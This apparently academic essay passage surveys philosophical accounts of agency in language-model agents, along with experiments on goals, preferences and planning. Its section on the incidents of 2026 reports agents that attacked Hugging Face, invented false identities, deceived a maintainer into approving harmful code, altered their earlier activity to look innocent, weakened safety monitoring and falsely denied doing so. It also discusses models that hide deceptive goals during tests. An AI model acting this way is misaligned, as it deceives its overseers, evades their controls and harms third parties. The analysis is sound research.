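Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for beliefs and desires in the agent's memory instead. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed and what it wants. The inhabitant uses a language model to plan the next day from these sentences every night, and to draw general conclusions about its values and relationships from time to time. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day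 party. It invited the others, asked what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this satisfies even Fodor's demanding theory of belief. The sentences are about something, they cause behaviour, and common-sense rules about belief and desire predict what happens. Fodor thought people have sentence-like structures in their brains, and the Smallville agents have actual sentences, stored in a file anyone can read. If the agents meet Fodor's conditions, they easily meet Dennett's. But if they feel nothing, they could still fail to have desires on theories that treat desire as partly a disposition to feel pleasure.

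The party sentence at least plays the causal role of a desire, because it sends the agent around town without any person reading it. Searle would say that the sentences still have only derived intentionality, like the words on a menu, and no meaning of their own, although a menu has no effect unless someone reads it.

A more practical problem is that the file may be incomplete, because the model's training also affects what it does with the file's sentences. An agent whose file contains only "fix the payments" might also tend to hide its mistakes, and the file would not record this. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* addresses this by looking at the model's internal representations and dispositions to act. Their approach is harder to apply than reading a file, but it is more likely to find goals that nobody wrote down.

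### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung scores systems on five dimensions and does not add the scores together. One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on the other four dimensions.

Dung thinks a language model without tools has no autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and no efficacy, because a person has to act on its text. The table's last column applies his scheme to the agents of 2026.

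| Dimension | What it takes | Model without tools | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming for certain states despite disturbances | Some: predicting text | More: keeps trying until the tests pass |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | None | Some: can run for hours, but someone usually starts it |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without a person in between | None | Considerable: changes files and accounts directly |
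| Planning | Working towards distant results through learned intermediate steps | Mostly within one reply | Over days, with the help of notes |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on its reasons | Disputed | Disputed |

The harness therefore makes a large difference to four of the scores without changing the model's weights. The comparison with a bacterium also becomes less puzzling, because a bacterium needs nobody to start it but cannot plan a repair to a payment system, so neither it nor the language-model agent has more agency overall.

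The fifth dimension is a stricter version of the standard account of action. Dung thinks Butlin's forward search is only a more advanced kind of goal pursuit. On Dung's proposal, someone who acts for a reason can also consider that reason and accept or reject it. A language-model agent can write "I was going to delete this file, but the owner may need it" and then leave the file alone. This counts as reflection on a reason only if the written sentence helped change the decision. Researchers can test this by editing such sentences and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

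### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Language models have neither. They turn one sequence of tokens into another by using statistical patterns.
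4. So they are not morally responsible, and responsibility stays with people and institutions.

Keshet says a language model can be faulty but not mistaken, like a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature, because the thermometer has no view about the temperature. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. He also denies that picking a token at random amounts to choosing, since randomness can make an output unpredictable without making it anyone's own.

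He is right that a random draw isn't a choice. But engineers can turn off the randomness and always take the most probable token, and the system will usually still do the job. If a language model chooses anything, it does so before the draw, in the process that gives "keep the file" a probability of 95% and "delete it" 5%. His point about the draw leaves open whether that process is a choice.

Keshet's description of training also leaves out reinforcement learning. He says that models learn to predict the next token of existing text and that sampling happens only afterwards, which is true of the first round of training. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own attempts, and the training adjusts it according to how they turn out. Butlin's case depends on this kind of learning.

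Keshet's best example is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking one in another, with no way to reconcile the two. This counts against treating the model as an agent with commitments. It is weaker against a thread or an assembly, because the two conversations may share nothing except the model, which is not enough reason to expect them to agree. An agent with a notes file can record that it promised not to touch the customer database, and check the note before each step. Keshet would say that the agent doesn't regard the promise as binding, and he may be right, but his example doesn't show this.

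Agency does not require moral responsibility, so language-model agents could have the kind of agency that cats have even if Keshet's argument succeeds.

### Whether the agency has to come from inside

*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) separates "agentic" systems, whose abilities depend on workflows that engineers built around them, from "agentive" ones, whose abilities arise from within. It compares systems on goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning, and argues that a genuine agent would contain all five itself. By this standard, today's products rely too much on the harness, which holds their goals in a prompt and their memory in a file.

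In some products, the model does little. An engineer might write a fixed procedure that searches the records, summarises the failures and emails the summary. The model fills in the text at each stage, but the engineer decided what would happen. If the model decides which records to search and when to stop, much more of the behaviour comes from the model.

But "inside" depends on what the agent is. If the agent is the whole assembly, the notes file is inside it. In 1998 Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind. People who reject this don't usually deny that Otto is still an agent.

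The point about learning is harder to answer. Downes (2026) quotes a passage that calls for learning to be "continuous and endogenous", with the agent changing its own parameters through experience. Most language-model agents today keep the same weights while they work and learn by taking notes. An agent that learns only this way might know what a task requires without ever getting better at doing it.

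Unlike Keshet, *Critique of Agent Model* gives a plan for building the missing parts, including a separate model of the world in which the system could try out its actions. So it belongs with the view that the right organisation could turn a program into an agent, under human oversight. The plan would not satisfy Shea, because a goal stored inside a system can still be an imposed purpose.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, had reached a similar position earlier. They set a threshold for artificial agents that the language models of the time did not meet, but thought that a memory like Smallville's, combined with tools for acting in a laboratory, might be a way to reach it. Engineers have since built much of this. A stricter test comes from *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024), which applies Barandiaran's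 conditions for minimal agency. As Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports, it concludes that current models are not agents. Better tools would not change this result, since a model with tools still does not produce or maintain itself.

### What experiments have found

In 2026, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from inside a model, which supports the claim that some models represent where they are and where they are going. But the model's world was a small grid, and the model did not choose its target.

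In 2025 Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and his colleagues asked whether models use their full ability when given a goal. They gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with simulated blocks, such as building a tall tower when each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong. They tested the necessary skills separately, used the results to estimate how well each model could do, and compared this with its actual performance. In a hypothetical case, a model whose skills should produce a tower of 90 centimetres might build one of only 72, perhaps because it measured each block once when it could have measured again.

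Most of the models did less than they were capable of. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. This suggests that ability and goal-directedness are separate properties. These models were from early 2025, but some agents in 2026 have caused trouble by being too determined.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety, studied goals that nobody had given the models. They described 500 possible outcomes, from small gifts to large numbers of deaths, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. They checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. No such scale exists if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

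Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models generally had more consistent preferences, some of them disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though nobody had trained it to give such answers. The researchers concluded that models develop value systems as they become more capable.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned such results the same year, in a study of whether models have stable cultural values. They found that small differences in how a question was presented greatly changed models' answers. For example, if a model values American and Japanese lives equally but has to choose between them, a slight association in its training data may decide the answer. Over many repetitions of the question, that slight bias would look like a firm exchange rate. Allowing the model to answer "neither"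 would help distinguish such a bias from a firm preference.

The two findings are compatible. A model can give consistent answers to one kind of question without having values that guide it elsewhere. The model also gives up nothing when it chooses between descriptions. It would be better evidence of a real preference if an agent gave up some of its score on an unrelated task to bring about the outcome it had said it preferred.

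In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found evidence of a more modest kind of goal. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to write a rhyming couplet whose first line was about seeing a carrot and having to "grab it". Activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared inside the model before it began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

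So a system that produces one token at a time can still represent how a sentence will end and choose the earlier words to fit. This weakens the common argument that a language model can't plan because it only predicts the next word. It also answers part of the worry about Davidson's phrase "in the right way", since the representation guided the whole line rather than just triggering it. But the plan covered only one line of verse. A month's work needs notes or some other memory, and the experiment did not test whether a goal would last that long.

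### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and a government institute reported several cases in which agents took serious actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic published an account of three incidents from its own security tests on 30 July. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities before their release, reported on an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5. According to Fourie's summary, the model invented several false identities while pursuing the goal of a security test and tried to deceive a software maintainer into approving harmful code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look innocent.

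In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Fourie treats the deception by Mythos 5 as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals. That fits the incident, but a false identity can serve many goals. The agent might have had a goal beyond its task, such as escaping oversight. It might have pursued its assigned task too persistently, without regard for limits that any employee would have understood. Or faulty grading during training might have rewarded results that passed a check, whether or not they were what people wanted. These explanations imply different behavior in other situations.

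| Situation | Goal beyond the task | Over-persistence | Faulty grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard does not get in the way of the task | May weaken it anyway | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| There is an easy, permitted way to finish | May still break rules | Takes it | Takes it, unless another way scores higher |
| A result would pass the check without doing the job | No clear prediction | Keeps working | Stops there |

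The explanations can also all be true, because faulty grading explains how a tendency arose and the other two describe what the agent is doing now. Training that rewards finished tasks and overlooks broken rules could produce the over-persistence that OpenAI suspected.

Over-persistence explains the false identities well, since they were a way to get the code approved. It explains the false denial less clearly. Lying might have helped the agent continue if it still had work to do, but it did nothing for the task if the work was finished. In that case, a better explanation might be that training had rewarded reports that sounded good. A wish to avoid oversight would also explain the denial. One denial isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and OpenAI was right not to claim that it was.

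*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) suggests that a model with "true agency" could keep a deceptive objective, and hide it, even as the prompt and test conditions change. Researchers could test for this by rerunning a case with different wording, a different task and a different apparent audience. Misconduct that appears only with one wording is probably a reaction to that wording. Good behavior in every version is harder to interpret, because an agent hiding a goal would behave well whenever it suspected a test.

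Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, argued that language agents are safer than other kinds of AI because they store their goals in plain language and behave as common sense about beliefs and desires would predict. The incidents partly support this, since the behaviour of Mythos 5 is easy to understand as that of someone who wants approval and will lie to get it. But such behaviour is easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and a readable record is less reassuring if the agent can tamper with it.

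### How much to say about what an agent wanted

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that people see minds very readily. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described a story of pursuit and fear. Fluent language has an even stronger effect, so a model's own account of its motives is weak evidence. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. They want descriptions of a system to match the abilities it has shown.

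Some people credit language models with human-like abilities, while others see shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this wider dispute to deep disagreements about language and thought. Investigators can justify some talk of goals without resolving those disagreements. For example, they can use the statement "It invented identities in order to get the code approved" because it has a testable implication, that the model would not have invented them if approval had been automatic. They can leave out "It resented being watched", since the added feeling makes no further difference to what anyone should expect.

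Explaining what the agent was trying to do does not settle who is responsible. Fourie distinguishes eight types of agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or group, and human or non-human.

| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| One human | Conventional | Conventional |
| A group of humans | Contested | Contested |
| One non-human | Controversial | Controversial |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Contested | Conventional |

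Legal agency here means the ability to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn lacks it, for example, because they have legal rights but can't sign a contract. Companies have legal agency without having to be shown to have a conscience, so Fourie thinks lawmakers could consider it for AI systems whose behaviour nobody can trace to a particular human decision. He wants developers and owners to remain responsible as well. He admits that it is unclear how to penalise such a system. He compares the system to an employee, who remains a separate legal person while working for a company.

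Courts could also ask the simpler question of whether anyone keeps the authority to change or cancel an agent's goals. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent "delegated" if someone does and "autonomous" if nobody does. A driverless car is delegated by this definition, because its owner picks the destination and can stop the trip. So is an agent that a company is testing, even when it does something the company never wanted. The company's authority to stop the agent is a good reason to hold the company responsible, whatever the agent's state of mind.

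The immediate harm to Hugging Face did not depend on whether these systems were really agents. The company faced the same attack whether the systems wanted something, persisted too long or had learned from a bad scoring rule. They could carry out the attack because they were skilled enough and had a route to the outside world. Closing that route would have protected Hugging Face in all three cases.

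Preventing the next incident depends more on the explanation. Clearer limits should help with over-persistence, and better scoring should help with faulty grading. Neither would be enough for an agent that was hiding a goal. If developers mistook the hidden goal for a scoring error and trained the agent until it passed the corrected tests, they might teach it only to behave well during tests.
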